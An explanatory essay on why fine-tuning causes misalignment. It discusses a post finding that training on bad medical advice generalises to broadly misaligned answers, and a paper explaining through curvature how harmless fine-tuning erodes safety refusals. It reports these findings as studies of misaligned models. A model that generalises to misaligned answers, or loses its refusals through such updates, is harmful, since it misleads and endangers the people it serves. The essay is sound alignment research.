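
The model could have learned a narrower lesson. A LessWrong post, *narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy*, describes training a model on bad medical advice while penalising changes in its answers to other questions. The penalty was the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities change. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to general questions. Without the penalty, about 60% of the medical advice was bad and about 40% of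 the answers to general questions were misaligned.

The general solution reached a lower loss on the medical training data than the narrow one, with a smaller change to the weights, and random noise raised its loss less. When the researchers removed the penalty from the narrow model and continued training, it became the general one.

A slope is enough to explain this. Let $n$ be a weight that makes only medical advice worse, and $m$ a weight that makes all advice worse and affects medical advice twice as strongly as $n$ does. Suppose the loss is

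$$\tfrac12(1-n-2m)^2+0.05\,(n^2+m^2),$$

where the last term is a small cost for large weights. If a strong penalty keeps $m$ at zero, training ends at $n=0.91$ with a loss of 0.045. When the penalty disappears, the loss slopes towards larger $m$, and training moves to $n=0.20$ and $m=0.39$. The loss there is 0.010, and the weights have moved less than half as far from zero.

This loss has curvatures of 0.1 and 5.1 everywhere, so it is a single bowl with no ridge. The narrow solution is a point on the side of the bowl, where only the penalty held the model in place. In the real experiment, the model's return to the general solution is evidence against a barrier around the narrow one, or at least against one too high for ordinary training noise to cross. A reader of the post asked whether there was a barrier on the path between the two solutions, but the researchers had no result at the time.

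To explain why the general solution has a lower loss, one of the researchers suggested in the discussion that a narrow model has to decide whether each question is medical, and that mistakes greatly increase its loss. If the model gives a training token a probability of 0.001 because it has misjudged the question, the loss on that token is 6.9. A model that gives bad advice about everything never has to make this decision. Nobody had tested this explanation when the researcher proposed it.

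The post contains one possible sign of a saddle. When the researchers trained LoRA adapters, the direction of learning changed abruptly, but this did not happen when they trained a single vector added to the model's activations. An adapter multiplies two sets of weights, which can create saddles and plateaus, as in the two-weight examples. The abrupt change could therefore come from the adapter rather than the original model's landscape. The researchers attribute it to the adapter learning several components.

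### A theory of safety loss through curvature

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning on harmless data can make them less likely to refuse. This is puzzling if refusal depends on only a few directions in parameter space, since an unrelated update should hardly overlap with them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the update starts out perpendicular to these directions and then bends towards them.

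Their theory starts from a model that is already optimal for safety, so that its safety loss has zero slope. It then needs three conditions:

- The safety loss curves steeply upward along a few sensitive directions and is nearly flat along the rest.
- The initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss is almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path towards them.

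Let $g$ and $H$ be the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and let $t$ be the number of steps times the learning rate. For small $t$, gradient descent moves the parameters by about

$$-t\,g+\tfrac12t^2\,Hg.$$

The first term misses the sensitive directions, but the second may not. If $Hg$ has a component of size $a$ along a sensitive direction, the model moves $\tfrac12at^2$ in that direction. When the safety loss has curvature $\lambda$ there, it rises by

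$$\tfrac12\lambda\left(\tfrac12at^2\right)^2=\tfrac18\lambda a^2t^4.$$

This is the fourth-power law. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so a smooth process can look like a sudden failure.

The law applies only for a limited time. If the initial gradient has a small component $\varepsilon$ along the sensitive direction, the model first moves $\varepsilon t$ in that direction. This movement is the larger one until $t=2\varepsilon/a$, and until then the damage grows roughly as $t^2$. Much later, the approximation breaks down. The assumption that the model is optimal for safety is also strong, although the researchers say that weaker conditions are enough. If the safety loss already had a slope, the damage could begin in proportion to $t$.

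None of this requires a ridge. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is $\tfrac12(x-1)^2+\tfrac12xy+\tfrac12y^2$ and the safety loss is $50y^2$. The fine-tuning loss is a bowl with curvatures of 0.5 and 1.5, and the safety loss is a valley, so neither has a ridge. At the origin, the fine-tuning gradient is $(-1, 0)$, which is perpendicular to the sensitive $y$-axis. The $xy$ term then makes $y$ negative as $x$ increases. The safety loss is about 0.000018 at $t=0.05$ and 0.00027 at $t=0.1$. It grows by a factor of about 15, close to the 16 that the law predicts.

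The paper's opening figure shows a path leaving a ridge that separates basins of low "alignment utility". The researchers labelled this landscape illustrative and did not measure it. In the theory, safer models have higher utility, so a ridge of high utility is a valley in the safety loss. In the theorems, the model is at the bottom of that valley.

The experiments test part of the theory. In two models with about 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, Springer, Lee and colleagues found that a few directions dominate an estimate of the safety loss's curvature. They then measured how far each fine-tuning run had moved the weights along these directions. When they trained all the weights, the runs that did more harm had mostly moved them further, with one data set as an exception. When they used LoRA, they found no clear relation.

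They did not test the fourth-power law by tracking the safety loss over time, and they found that calculating the curvature that turns the path would take too much computation. The damage did not occur in every run, although they describe it as inevitable under their conditions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the larger model's harmfulness score was 1.11 before LoRA training and 1.10 after it, whether the training used mathematics problems or summaries of conversations.

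If the theory is right, curvature should also steer the model towards the sensitive directions in every run on the same data, whatever the seed, whereas under the ridge hypothesis a model balanced between safe and unsafe behaviour would sometimes fall to the safe side. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated its fine-tuning with five seeds and found that harmfulness rose substantially in every case. The scores varied most for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, from 0.73 to 0.82, so the seed affected how unsafe the model became but not whether it became unsafe.
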